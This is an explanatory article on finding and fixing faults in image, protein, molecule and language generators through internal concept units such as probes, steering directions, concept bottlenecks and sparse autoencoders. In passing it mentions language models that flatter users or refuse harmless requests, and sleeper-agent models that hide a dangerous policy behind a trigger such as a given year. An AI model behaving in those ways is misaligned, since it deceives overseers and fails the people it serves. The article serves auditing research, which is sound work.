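# Debugging and auditing generative models through their internal concepts

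## What concept units are and what faults they can reveal

A generative model is a computer program that learns from many examples of images, text, proteins or molecules and then produces new ones. Most are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic with millions or billions of adjustable numbers (the weights) that a training procedure sets. Nobody writes the rules such a model follows to draw a face or answer a question, so when it does either badly, there is no line of code to correct. One way to look for the fault is to examine the numbers the model computes while producing its output. Some of these numbers rise and fall with a concept people can name, such as smiling in a picture or flattery in a reply. Researchers use them to find out what is wrong with a model and, where they can, to fix it.

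### How the main generative models work

A generative adversarial network (GAN) has two competing networks. The generator turns a list of random numbers, the latent code, into an image. The discriminator learns to tell real images from generated ones, while training adjusts the generator so that the discriminator fails more often. Much of the early work on internal concepts used GANs that generate faces. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) introduced StyleGAN, in which a small network first converts the latent code into a second code of 512 numbers. The generator receives the same second code at each of its 18 layers, from coarse layers that work on a 4 by 4 grid to fine layers at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels.

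A variational autoencoder compresses each training image into a short code and learns to rebuild the image from it. Training also keeps the codes close to a simple random distribution, so that decoding a code drawn from that distribution produces a new image.

Engineers train a diffusion model by adding noise to images in many small steps and teaching a network to remove it. The model then generates a picture by starting from pure noise and applying the network repeatedly. The content settles early. In *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020), images generated from the same noisy intermediate state shared gender, hair colour, eyewear and pose, although none of this was visible in the noisy state.

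A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far, appends it to the text, and repeats. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, and each layer adds its output to that list.

### Activations and the three forms of concept unit

A layer's activations are the numbers it produces for a given input, so they change with every input, while the model's weights stay fixed once training ends. A concept unit is any internal quantity of a model that people interpret as one human-understandable concept. It can be a neuron, a direction or a learned feature.

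A neuron is a single number in a layer. In an image network its counterpart is a channel, which holds one value for each position in the picture. Sometimes a single channel controls one concept. In *StyleSpace Analysis*, Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020) searched the image generator StyleGAN2 for single channels that control a given attribute of a portrait. They found at least one for 16 of 26 attributes, and exactly one each for black hair and gray hair. For the other ten, including "young" and "chubby", they found none that changed the attribute without changing others too. In language models, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*. One proposed explanation is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it must spread each concept over many neurons.

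A direction is a weighted combination of all the neurons in a layer. If a layer has 512 neurons, its activations for one input are a point in a space of 512 dimensions, and a concept may correspond to movement along one line through that space. The simplest way to find the line is the difference of means. Writing *h* for the activations,

*v* = average of *h* over inputs with the concept − average of *h* over inputs without it.

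Another way is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a concept from activations, and take the direction perpendicular to its decision boundary. Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) did this for face generators in *InterFaceGAN*. They generated 500,000 faces and scored each for attributes such as smiling, age and eyeglasses. For each attribute, they trained a linear classifier on latent codes drawn from the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring faces. With an older generator, Progressive GAN, the classifiers were over 95% accurate on held-out faces from these extremes. On the remaining 480,000 faces, which include all the doubtful cases, accuracy was only "over 75%", so testing on clear examples alone can overstate how well a direction captures a concept.

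Both methods need somebody to choose the concept beforehand. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites activations as a few active features out of many. It learns these features without labels, and a person names them afterwards by looking at the inputs that activate them. The names can be wrong, and Barez and colleagues warn that many extracted features may have no causal role in the model. They also point out that a network may use concepts for which people have no word, which any method that depends on naming will miss.

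### Encoding a concept and relying on it

A model encodes a concept if a probe can read it from the activations, and relies on the concept if changing it in the activations changes the output. A model can do either without the other more easily than one might expect.

A probe can read hair colour from the code that enters the coarse layers of a StyleGAN face generator, even though those layers do not control it. The same code normally enters every layer, so whatever a probe can read at one layer it can read at all of them. Wu and colleagues tested how well simple predictors recover 31 portrait attributes from this code in StyleGAN2 and obtained a score of 0.97 out of a possible 1. When Karras and colleagues gave the coarse layers the code of a second face, the picture took on that face's pose, general shape and eyeglasses but kept the hair colour of the first. The colours changed when the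 second code went to the fine layers.

This example combines results from two versions of the model, and Karras and colleagues showed the swap in sample pictures but did not measure its effect. Shen and colleagues measured the effect for other attributes, using only StyleGAN. They moved the code along an attribute's direction at only some of the layers and recorded how much the attribute's score rose in the resulting face.

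| Layers edited | Rise in pose score | Rise in smile score |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 0–1 | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| 2–3 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 4–5 | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| 6–7 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 8–17 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

A probe would easily detect smiling in the code entering layer 12, but trying to repair a fault with smiles at that layer would change almost nothing.

The same logic holds for language. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) puts it as a condition: a property has to be extractable from the activations for the model to use it, but being extractable is not enough. To settle the matter one has to intervene, that is, change the unit by hand and watch what follows, which is also the advice of *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026). Steering raises or lowers a concept by adding a multiple of its direction, so that *h* becomes *h* + *αv*, with *α* setting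 the strength. Ablation removes the unit's contribution. For a neuron this usually means setting it to zero; for a direction it means subtracting the part of *h* that lies along it:

*h* − (*h*·*v* / *v*·*v*) *v*.

If altering a concept unit changes the output, that is evidence that the model relies on the concept. An unchanged output is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

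### The faults

Debugging is finding and repairing a known or suspected fault, while auditing is searching for faults that nobody has named. This difference affects the choice of concept unit. Someone who suspects that a face generator confuses glasses with old age can collect examples of both and compute a direction for each. An auditor has no list of concepts to start from, so Barez and colleagues consider methods that discover concepts more useful for unknown failures than methods that require a list in advance.

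The most obvious fault is a visual artifact, a part of an image that looks broken. Shen and colleagues labelled 4,000 defective faces from Progressive GAN by hand and found a direction that separated bad images from good ones. Moving a bad face's code along this direction gradually corrected some of the defects.

The researchers saw a fault and found a direction that influences it. They did not find out why the generator produces such faces, and they did not change its weights, so the same code will still produce the same broken face. Claims that a fault existed, that its cause was found and that the model improved each need their own evidence.

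A missing mode is a kind of content in the training data that the model rarely or never produces. *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) compared 10,000 generated images of churches with 10,000 real ones, using a program that assigns every pixel to one of 336 object classes. People, cars and fences covered less of the generated images than of the real ones. The generator left these objects out rather than drawing them badly, and what remained looked good, so a person looking through the samples would probably not notice the omissions.

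The opposite fault is overproducing a concept. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares how SAE features are distributed in natural images and in the output of four popular image generators. It scores each feature, counting those above 0.9 as exaggerated and those below 0.1 as suppressed. Wooden background textures and palm trees were exaggerated. DVD discs were suppressed, and so were bird feeders, which an auditor would probably not think to check for.

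A spurious link is a tie between two concepts that the model learned from its data but that should not hold. When Shen and colleagues added eyeglasses to faces from Progressive GAN, the faces also looked considerably older, though making a face older barely affected its eyeglasses score. Eyeglasses and age do go together in the training photographs, so the generator had learned a real correlation. The link is still a fault because putting glasses on a person should not age them.

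When the skew or the link concerns a group of people, it is a social bias. In the same generator, for example, making a face older also tended to make it male. Deciding that this is a fault requires a judgement about what the model is for, which can't be made by measuring its activations.

In language models, the fault is usually in the model's behavior, such as flattering the user or refusing harmless requests. Barez and colleagues describe a harder case, the sleeper agent, which behaves normally in one context, such as when the year is given as 2023, but follows a hidden, dangerous policy in another.

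### Why overall scores miss them

The usual score for image generators is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far generated images are from real ones as a group. The evaluator passes both sets through a standard image classifier, records its activations and summarises each set by an average *μ* and a covariance matrix *Σ*, which describes how the activations vary together. With *r* for real and *g* for generated,

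FID = ‖*μ*ᵣ − *μ*ᵍ‖² + Tr(*Σ*ᵣ + *Σ*ᵍ − 2(*Σ*ᵣ*Σ*ᵍ)^½),

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower is better. On one set of face photographs, Karras and colleagues brought the figure down from 8.04 with Progressive GAN to 4.40 with StyleGAN. That is a real improvement, but nobody can tell from the two numbers whether the new model draws better hats or fewer broken ears.

Part of the trouble is that the distance combines many differences into one number, which hardly changes if the model leaves out an object that is rare in the data. Bau and colleagues calculated a version of the distance from their object counts. For bedrooms, it fell from 428.4 for an older GAN to 85.2 for Progressive GAN and 22.6 for StyleGAN. Even StyleGAN produced too few doors, wardrobes and people, which showed only in the separate counts for each class.

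FID is even less suited to detecting spurious links and social biases. It measures how closely generated images resemble the reference images, normally the training set, so a generator could get a perfect score while reproducing every bias in the data. If older people in that set are mostly men with glasses, a generator that reproduces the pattern gets a better score. Shen and colleagues found that in faces generated by Progressive GAN, the correlations among gender, age and eyeglasses were close to those in the training photographs.

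Average accuracy can mislead in a similar way. Suppose a classifier judges age only by glasses, and the test set holds 950 faces on which that rule works and 50 young people who wear glasses. Its accuracy is 95%, but its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where it does worst, is zero. Worst-group accuracy can expose reliance on a spurious link only if somebody has thought of the right subgroup and labelled it. Similarly, a test set that never contains a language model's hidden trigger won't reveal the behaviour that the trigger causes.

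*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) concludes that standard evaluations detect failures but cannot explain where they come from. Some failures also go undetected, as the missing people and fences show.

### The order of the work

The first step is to obtain concept units. Developers can build them in before training, for instance with a concept bottleneck, a layer that predicts named concepts, which the model then uses to produce its output. Researchers can also extract units after training from a model that wasn't designed to have them. The next step is to test whether each unit represents the concept it is labeled with and whether the model relies on it, because a wrong label would affect every later step. Developers who still control training can monitor the units as the model learns and perhaps catch a fault as it forms. Otherwise, the search for faults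 begins with the finished model.

After finding a fault and a plausible cause, an auditor can try to repair the model by steering or ablating the unit, or by retraining the model. The auditor then checks the repair, starting with whether the original fault is still there. Orgad and colleagues also want evidence that the model's other abilities have not suffered and that the method worked better than simpler remedies, such as rewording the prompt or ordinary fine-tuning.

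## Building concept units into a model and watching them during training

Researchers first built concept bottlenecks into classifiers, where a list of named concepts can be enough to predict the label. Such a list isn't enough for a generator, because it can't cover everything in a photograph of a face. In *Concept Bottleneck Generative Models*, Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues (2024) built a bottleneck for image generators that can also represent what the list omits. They proposed using it to find faults during and after training.

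### Inside the layer

The layer divides a generator into a part that comes before it and a part that comes after. The earlier part produces a list of numbers, *h*. For each named concept *i*, three steps follow:

1. A small network converts *h* into two embeddings (short lists of numbers). One, *w*ᵢ⁺, represents the concept as present and the other, *w*ᵢ⁻, represents it as absent.
2. A second small network takes both embeddings and outputs *ĉ*ᵢ, the probability that the concept is present.
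3. The layer mixes the two embeddings in that proportion:

*w*ᵢ = *ĉ*ᵢ*w*ᵢ⁺ + (1 − *ĉ*ᵢ)*w*ᵢ⁻.

The layer also produces an extra unlabeled embedding, *u*, which carries the rest of the picture, such as the background. The layer joins the mixed embeddings and *u* into one long list and passes it to the later part of the generator.

To intervene, a user overwrites *ĉ*ᵢ. Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, and for "smiling" *w*⁺ is (2, 0) and *w*⁻ is (0, 1). For a face that is probably not smiling, with *ĉ* = 0.1, the layer passes on

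0.1 × (2, 0) + 0.9 × (0, 1) = (0.2, 0.9).

If the user sets the probability to 1, the layer passes on (2, 0) instead, and a setting of 0.5 gives (1, 0.5). The other embeddings stay the same, and the generator produces a new picture from the altered list. Whether the new face smiles depends on what the later part of the generator learned to do with those two numbers.

### Where the layer sits and how it learns

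In a variational autoencoder, the bottleneck is the first layer of the decoder. Diffusion models usually have a U-Net, a network that shrinks the noisy picture to a coarse grid and then enlarges it again. The bottleneck follows the U-Net's middle block. In a GAN, it comes before the generator. In StyleGAN, it comes after the small network that produces the second code, so every later layer receives the concept embeddings.

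GANs pose an extra problem because their latent codes are random and so have no concept labels. Ismail and colleagues add an encoder that compresses a labelled training image into a latent code, then use the image's labels for that code.

Training minimises a sum of three terms:

*L* = *L*(task) + *α* *L*(concept) + *β* *L*(orthogonality),

where *α* and *β* set how much the last two count. The task term is whatever the model family normally minimises. The concept term penalises wrong probabilities. If an image does show a smile, the penalty is −ln *ĉ*, which is about 0.1 when *ĉ* is 0.9 and about 2.3 when *ĉ* is 0.1.

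The orthogonality term is the average absolute cosine similarity between each concept embedding and *u*. Without it, *u* might also encode the smile, and the generator could use *u* instead of *ĉ* to draw it, which is a form of concept leakage. The term discourages this but can't rule it out. In the example above, the embedding for "smiling" was (0.2, 0.9). If *u* were (0.9, −0.2), which is that embedding rotated by 90 degrees, the cosine and the penalty would both be zero, but *u* would hold exactly the same information.

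### How well the layer steers

To measure steering, Ismail and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each concept, with at least 98% accuracy on real images. For each concept, they collected 1,000 latent codes that produced pictures in which the classifier did not detect the concept. They then switched the concept on and counted how many of the new pictures the classifier detected it in. They compared the results with those of standard models that either take the desired concepts as input or use a classifier to guide generation. The scores below are average percentages for birds from the CUB dataset and faces from the CelebA dataset.

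| Model | 10 bird concepts | 8 face concepts | 40 face concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional GAN | 5.4 | 8.7 | 2.9 |
| Auxiliary classifier GAN (ACGAN) | 18.5 | 9.2 | 1.2 |
| GAN with bottleneck (CB-GAN) | 21.3 | 25.6 | 23.1 |
| Diffusion, classifier-free guidance | 2.7 | 7.15 | 5.1 |
| Diffusion, classifier guidance | 2.1 | 6.8 | 5.4 |
| Diffusion with bottleneck | 14.8 | 13.8 | 12.6 |
| Conditional autoencoder | 1.2 | 5.9 | 5.3 |
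| Autoencoder with bottleneck | 10.7 | 16.3 | 15.5 |

The bottleneck model has the highest success rate in every column, and it holds up much better than the two other GANs as the list of concepts grows. But even the best version fails about three times out of four. These figures are averages, and success varies widely by concept. CB-GAN succeeded 53.7% of the time with "male" but only 8.2% with "mouth open", where ACGAN reached 13.5%. ACGAN also overtook CB-GAN when the researchers changed four or more concepts at once.

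They also removed parts of CB-GAN one at a time. On the eight face concepts, the score fell from 25.6 to 19.9 without the orthogonality term, to 16.5 without the unnamed embedding and to 11.0 without the concept term. The last score is still higher than ACGAN's 9.2, which is odd because nothing ties a given switch to its label without the concept term. Some pictures probably cross the classifier's threshold whenever anything about them changes. If so, part of every score in the table comes from these accidental crossings.

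The layer has little effect on image quality. On CelebA, FID worsened from 9.0 to 9.1 for StyleGAN2 and from 9.1 to 9.3 for the diffusion model, but improved from 8.4 to 8.2 for the autoencoder. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that bottlenecks often lose accuracy because they discard information outside the chosen concepts. The unnamed embedding seems to prevent that loss here, since removing it from CB-GAN raised FID to 44.1. However, this also means that a large part of every image passes through values with no named concept attached.

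These results need independent confirmation. Kulkarni, Yan and colleagues (2025) report in *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks* that they could not reproduce the results and that code was available only for the GAN.

### Concept curves and histograms

To debug the model during training, the developer sets aside some labelled images and regularly checks how accurately the layer predicts each concept on them. If the accuracy for a concept stays at the level of guessing, the layer has not learned that concept. After training, the developer generates random samples, records the predicted probability *ĉ*ᵢ of each concept in each sample, and plots a histogram for every concept. If a fifth of the training images contain something red, for example, about a fifth of the samples should have a high probability for "red".

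To test the curves, Ismail and colleagues deliberately broke some models by training them on randomly assigned concept labels, and trained others on the true labels. They did this with a GAN for Color-MNIST (coloured handwritten digits) and a diffusion model for CelebA. The models with random labels never predicted the concepts better than chance.

A second test, again with a GAN on Color-MNIST, randomised only the labels for "red" and left "green" correct. The training loss for green fell in both the sound and the broken model, but the loss for red fell only in the sound one. Histograms of the finished models also showed that the broken model did not reproduce the distribution of red. So the method can identify which concept failed.

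This is still an easy test, because any classifier trained on random labels will do no better than guessing on new images. An ordinary classifier without a generator would have revealed the same problem with less computation. The researchers also knew the cause because they had planted it, and they trained the sound model separately on good labels from the start. The experiment therefore shows that the curves can reveal a fault, but nobody in it found an unknown cause or improved a faulty model.

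Real labelling errors are often consistent, which makes them harder to catch this way. If someone swaps two labels throughout a dataset, the layer can learn the swapped labels as easily as the correct ones, and its accuracy will look high if the validation labels contain the same swap.

Ismail and colleagues planted such an error in a further experiment. They swapped the labels of two painters, Vincent van Gogh and Thomas Kinkade, and added about a thousand pictures of filled cups labeled "empty". They then trained a diffusion model with four named concepts. Switching on "Kinkade" produced pictures in Van Gogh's style, and switching on "empty" produced full cups. These mismatches led them to the faulty labels in the training data.

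The paper contrasts this with an ordinary text-to-image model, which drew full cups for the prompt "Empty Cup" with no indication of why. The contrast is weaker than it sounds, since anyone who typed "Van Gogh" and got a Kinkade would also suspect the labels. With the bottleneck, the user can at least rule out a misread prompt, because they know the concept was switched on. But it still took an intervention and a person looking at the picture to expose the swap, because a probability of 1 for "Kinkade" would have looked normal in a histogram.

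A histogram is also useful only if the probabilities match the pictures. To check this, the researchers switched concepts in 50 random samples and judged the results by eye. For the autoencoder on CelebA, the pictures matched the settings for "male" and "smiling" 87% of the time. In the steering test, however, the same type of model succeeded only 14.3% of the time with "male" and 19.4% with "smiling". Part of the gap may arise because the steering test used only pictures that lacked the concept, while some of the 50 samples may have needed no change. The check would be worth repeating with a stricter procedure before relying on the histograms.

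### What the labels cost

In the basic method, every training image needs a label for every concept. Ismail and colleagues found a version that needs fewer labels, in which the model trains on all the images but skips the concept term in the loss for those without labels. On CelebA, labelling about 20% of the images was enough to match the steering scores from full labelling.

Even when labels are easy to get, the method covers only the concepts on the list. If a face generator has a fault involving hats and "hat" is not on the list, the information about hats passes through *u*, and no curve or histogram will show the fault.

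In some fields, software can produce the labels. Chemists can compute from a molecule's structure whether it contains a given ring or group of atoms, and biologists can compute a protein's electric charge from its sequence. This helps explain why some of the later bottlenecks are for proteins and molecules.

### Proteins and molecules

In *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design*, Ismail, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) trained models that fill in masked amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. The models have between 24 million and 3 billion parameters and cover 718 concepts. When a protein had no label for a concept, the researchers left that concept out of its loss.

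Steering worked far better than it had for images. The researchers masked 5% of a protein sequence, set a new value for one of 14 computable properties and had the model fill in the masked positions. The property moved in the intended direction almost every time, compared with about 50% by chance, and it moved about three times as far as in comparable conditional models. When they adjusted two properties at once, both moved in the intended direction in 94% of cases. These results were calculated from the sequences, not measured on proteins made in a laboratory.

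The protein models also offer a new way to look for faults. Their last layer is linear, so a developer can read the weight between each concept and each amino acid. In a sound model, "aromaticity" had high weights for the three aromatic amino acids, F, Y and W. The weights for electric charge were negative for acidic amino acids and positive for basic ones, as a chemist would expect.

To test the method, the researchers trained a 24-million-parameter model with a badly scaled aromaticity label. The weights for aromaticity were close to zero for every amino acid, so the researchers concluded that the model would be unable to control the property, and an intervention confirmed this. They had also introduced this fault deliberately, but the test is more convincing than the one with random labels because they predicted the model's behavior from its weights. A developer could run the same check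 on a new model in minutes, without generating any proteins.

The molecular version has so far been used only for steering. In *Interpretable and Steerable Molecular Graph Generation using Concept Bottlenecks*, Balaji, Kumar and Varshney (2026) name debugging as one of their aims but report no debugging experiment. They added a bottleneck, with 10 or 35 substructures as concepts, to an autoencoder that generates molecules of up to nine heavy atoms. This brought the distribution of generated molecules closer to that of real ones, lowering the Fréchet ChemNet distance (a chemical counterpart of FID) from 6.60 to between 4.49 and 6.14.

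The steering results were mixed. With 10 balanced concepts (each present in roughly half the molecules), the bottleneck added the requested substructure in 32.0% of cases, compared with 16.1% for a conditional model. With 35 concepts chosen to be uncorrelated, it did slightly worse than the conditional model at adding substructures (13.5% compared with 15.1%) and clearly worse at removing them.

Some of the failures may come from impossible requests, since switching on one substructure while holding all the others fixed can describe a molecule that does not exist. Balaji and colleagues therefore also steered towards the nearest combination of concepts found in the training data. The bottleneck then beat the conditional model on every concept set, which suggests that impossible requests had caused some of the failures.

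Something else is probably wrong as well. For the 10 balanced concepts, the layer's predictions matched the generated molecule only 63.5% of the time, and guessing would score about 50%. Balaji and colleagues suspect concept leakage, made worse by an overly simple concept network, which they plan to replace. They have not yet tested either the suspected cause or the remedy.

### Text

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) adds a bottleneck layer to the language model Llama3-8B. Some neurons in this layer each stand for a topic or sentiment, and the others have no label. To keep concept information out of the unlabelled neurons, the researchers use adversarial training, in which a small classifier learns to predict the concept from those neurons while the neurons learn to make it fail. The table gives results with and without adversarial training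 on four text datasets. Accuracy is the share of texts whose concept the labelled neurons identify correctly. Steerability is the share of generated texts that match the concept a user switched on.

| Dataset | Accuracy with | Accuracy without | Steerability with | Steerability without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 0.964 | 0.968 | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Yelp | 0.986 | 0.983 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| AGnews | 0.944 | 0.942 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
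| DBpedia | 0.992 | 0.993 | 0.76 | 0.21 |

Accuracy curves alone don't show whether a model's output depends on its concept neurons. On DBpedia, the model without adversarial training identified the concept 99.3% of the time, but switching a concept on worked only 21% of the time. The labelled neurons encoded the concept, but the output hardly relied on them. To catch this during training, a developer has to run interventions on saved copies of the model as well as measure accuracy.

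Sun and colleagues used their finished models for detection and steering. Their chatbot, which had four labelled neurons, recognised harmful requests with an accuracy of 0.9996 and followed the user's setting for a harmless or toxic reply with a score of 0.91. They did not use the layer to look for unknown faults in the chatbot.

### A fault that nobody planted

The largest of these models is Steerling-8B, from Guide Labs, the company where Ismail and Adebayo continued this line of work. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, which has 8 billion parameters and fills in several masked words at a time. An automatic pipeline produced a list of over 33,000 concepts and labelled about 11 billion passages with them. The model scores within roughly 10% of the average score of similar open models that used 2 to 16 times more computing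 power.

Steerling's bottleneck writes the activation just before the output as a sum,

*h* = *k* + *u* + *ε*,

where *k* comes from the labelled concepts, *u* from a larger set of concepts the model finds for itself, and *ε* is whatever remains. After every 50 billion words and word pieces of training text, the team saved a copy of the model and computed four measures:

- the error in predicting the labelled concepts;
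- the overlap between *k* and *u*, where lower is better;
- the share of each prediction that comes from *k* and *u* together instead of from *ε*;
- a rating from 1 to 5, given by another language model, of how well the words a concept promotes match its name.

The third measure rose from 0.62 to 0.85. This figure includes the concepts in *u*, which have no labels, so it does not mean that people could understand 85% of each prediction.

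The second measure revealed a real fault. The overlap stayed low for most of the run, then rose sharply in the last third to a peak of about 2.7. Madsen and colleagues had noticed this and other warning signs, including falling scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. They expected some of these signs to clear up, so they let training continue to its planned end.

Afterwards they compared the curves with the training schedules and found that two changes coincided with the rise in overlap. The share of masked words had climbed towards 80%, which left the model little text to work from, and the model was by then relying more on its own concept predictions and less on the true labels. These changes plausibly explain the rise, but the evidence for this is their timing. Earlier experiments with smaller models had not shown the effect.

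To test whether masking explained the fall in MMLU, they started from the finished model, which scored 0.298, and trained one copy with masking at all levels and another with heavy masking. The first copy's score rose to 0.416, and the second's fell to 0.280. This is good evidence that heavy masking harmed general knowledge, but they compared only benchmark scores, not the overlap between *k* and *u*.

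The model responded poorly to steering, although the four measures did not show it. The team discovered this by adding concept directions to the activations of a copy saved late in training and having a language model rate the resulting text from 0 to 2. For 72 random concepts, steering scored 1.07 for the presence of the concept and 0.97 for the quality of the writing. Naming and describing the concept in the prompt scored 0.91 and 1.59. About a third of the concepts never became active in the bottleneck, however strongly the team steered. An average over 33,000 concepts can easily hide such failures, whereas separate curves, like those for the image models, might have shown which concepts were weak. Madsen and colleagues attribute the poor steering to the absence of added directions during training.

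They then trained the model on another 150 billion tokens, changing the data, the masking and the use of true labels, and adding a phase devoted to steering. In their later evaluation, the overlap between *k* and *u* was 1.55, well below the earlier peak. If the two measurements are comparable, the fault shrank, but nobody can tell which change was responsible because so many were made together.

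## Adding or extracting concept units after training

Guide Labs could build a bottleneck into Steerling because it trained the model itself. Most people who want to examine a generator start with a finished one, and retraining it with a bottleneck would cost far too much. They can still get concept units by adding a small network that predicts chosen concepts, or by analysing the activations the model already produces.

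### A bottleneck for a finished generator

In *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks*, Kulkarni and colleagues freeze a generator's weights and split the generator in two. The first half turns a latent code into activations *h*, and the second half turns *h* into an image *x*. They place a concept bottleneck autoencoder (CB-AE) between the halves. Its encoder converts *h* into predictions for the named concepts plus an unnamed embedding of 40 numbers. Its decoder converts both back into activations *h*′, which the second half turns into an image *x*′.

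Only the encoder and decoder learn. Three kinds of loss guide them:

- The reconstruction loss penalises differences between *h* and *h*′ and between *x* and *x*′, so that inserting the autoencoder changes the picture as little as possible.
- The alignment loss penalises concept predictions that disagree with the labels for *x*.
- The intervention loss trains the switches themselves. The procedure changes a concept's value, decodes the result and draws the new picture, and the loss is high if the labeller does not find the new value there.

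Ismail and colleagues trained their built-in layer without a term like the third one, so their training did not directly penalize a switch that failed to change the picture. This may be one reason their steering scores were low.

The frozen generator supplies the pictures and an existing classifier labels them, so the method needs no photographs or human labelling. For a concept that no classifier covers, the labels can come from CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text.

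Kulkarni and colleagues also propose a cheaper method, the concept controller. It has no decoder, only a network Ω that predicts the concepts from *h*. To steer, the user chooses the desired concept values *c*\*, and an optimiser searches for a small change *δ* that makes

*L*(Ω(*h* + *δ*), *c*\*)

as low as possible, where *L* measures the disagreement between predicted and desired concepts. The search has a limit: no single number in *δ* may exceed a fixed size *ε*. The second half of the generator then draws a picture from *h* + *δ*.

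Kulkarni and colleagues compare both methods with the earlier bottleneck. Steerability is again the percentage of interventions that succeed. A V100 is an older Nvidia processor for AI work.

| Method | Steerability (%) | Training time (V100-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier built-in bottleneck | 25.60 | 240 |
| CB-AE | 47.34 | 29.5 |
| Concept controller | 51.14 | 8.3 |

The steering scores in one column come from a GAN that generates 64-by-64-pixel faces, while the training times in the other are for a diffusion model. Kulkarni and colleagues copied the 25.60 from the earlier paper, which used 1,000 samples, whereas they used 5,000. The 240 hours are the time needed to train the diffusion model, used as a proxy for the training time of a bottleneck that requires training from scratch. Someone who already has a finished model saves most of that time, but someone starting from nothing has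 to train the generator either way. The comparison also lacks a concept accuracy for the earlier bottleneck because Kulkarni and colleagues could not reproduce that model.

Another limitation is that the steering score measures only whether the requested concept appeared, not what else changed. If adding a smile also turned the face into a woman's, the intervention would still count as a success.

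Any mistake the labelling classifier makes passes into the units. When Kulkarni and colleagues replaced a stronger labeller with CLIP, concept accuracy fell from 86.04% to 67.26%. As with swapped labels, a test that uses the same classifier won't reveal a consistent error. In an audit, a labeller that links eyeglasses with age could make a correct generator look faulty.

Balaji and colleagues also tried the controller on their molecule generator, where it performed much worse. It predicted substructures more accurately than the built-in bottleneck on all four concept sets (76.7% against 71.1% on the best one). But it added a requested substructure in only 13% to 20% of cases, which was better than the ordinary conditional model on two concept sets and worse on the other two. Steering towards the nearest combination of concepts in the training data had helped the built-in bottleneck, but it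 reduced the controller's success rate to between 5% and 9%.

They also measured side effects. When the controller tried to add one substructure, 67% to 71% of the other concepts did not change, compared with 75% to 79% for the conditional model. Allowing a larger *δ* makes the addition more likely to succeed but also changes more of the other concepts.

A weakness in the controller's search could explain part of this. The optimiser's only objective is to satisfy Ω, so it may change *h* in a way that raises Ω's prediction for "ring" without giving the molecule a ring. This resembles an adversarial attack, in which someone looks for a tiny change to a picture that makes a classifier give the wrong answer.

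### Sparse autoencoders

Both methods need a list of concepts, which a sparse autoencoder does without. It rebuilds each activation vector *h* as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned set. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, describe the standard version, in which an encoder computes a strength for every feature and a decoder adds up the corresponding directions:

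*f* = ReLU(*E*(*h* − *b*) + *c*),

*ĥ* = *Df* + *b*.

*E* and *D* are matrices of learned weights, *b* and *c* are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of *D* is the direction that belongs to one feature. Training minimises

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *λ*‖*f*‖₁.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of all the strengths multiplied by a constant *λ*, and it pushes most of them to zero.

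This penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate the strength of the features that remain. Suppose a single feature accounts for an activation, with a true strength of 3 along a direction of length 1. If the autoencoder gives it strength *a*, the loss is (3 − *a*)² + *λa*, which is lowest at *a* = 3 − *λ*/2. With *λ* = 1, the autoencoder gives the feature a strength of 2.5 instead of 3.

The Top-K rule avoids the problem by keeping the *K* largest strengths and setting the rest to zero. If the encoder computes 0.9, 0.2, 3.1 and 0.4 and *K* is 2, only 3.1 and 0.9 are kept. This guarantees sparsity, so training can minimise the reconstruction error alone. Gao and colleagues found that Top-K reconstructed the activations better than the penalty did for the same number of active features. However, Top-K forces simple and complicated inputs to use the same number of features. *BatchTopK Sparse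 Autoencoders* (2024) relaxes this by keeping the largest strengths across a batch of inputs, so *K* is only the average number of features per input.

Large autoencoders tend to end up with many dead features, which no longer activate. Gao and colleagues cite another team's run in which only 12 million of 34 million features were still active at the end of training, and in their own tests up to 90% became dead without countermeasures. They prevented most of this by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss that trains dead features to reconstruct some of the remaining error. Their largest autoencoder, trained on GPT-4 activations over 40 billion tokens of text, had 16 million features, of which 7% were dead.

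Extracting concept units from a trained model takes a lot of compute, but according to *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), it takes orders of magnitude less than the original training.

To test how much of GPT-4 the autoencoder's features capture, Gao and colleagues replaced the model's activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction. On the usual measure, the reconstruction recovered 98.2% of the performance lost when the activations are set to zero. But zeroing a whole layer damages a language model so badly that almost any reconstruction scores well on this measure, so they also estimated how much computing power it would take to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-4 did with the reconstruction in place. It would take only 10% of the computing power used to train GPT-4. An auditor who looks only at the features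 could therefore easily miss a fault in the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

### Naming the features

Researchers usually name a feature by running a large collection of texts through the model and picking the few that activate the feature most strongly, a method *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) calls MaxAct. A person or another language model then writes a short description of what these texts have in common. For an image generator, the examples are pictures.

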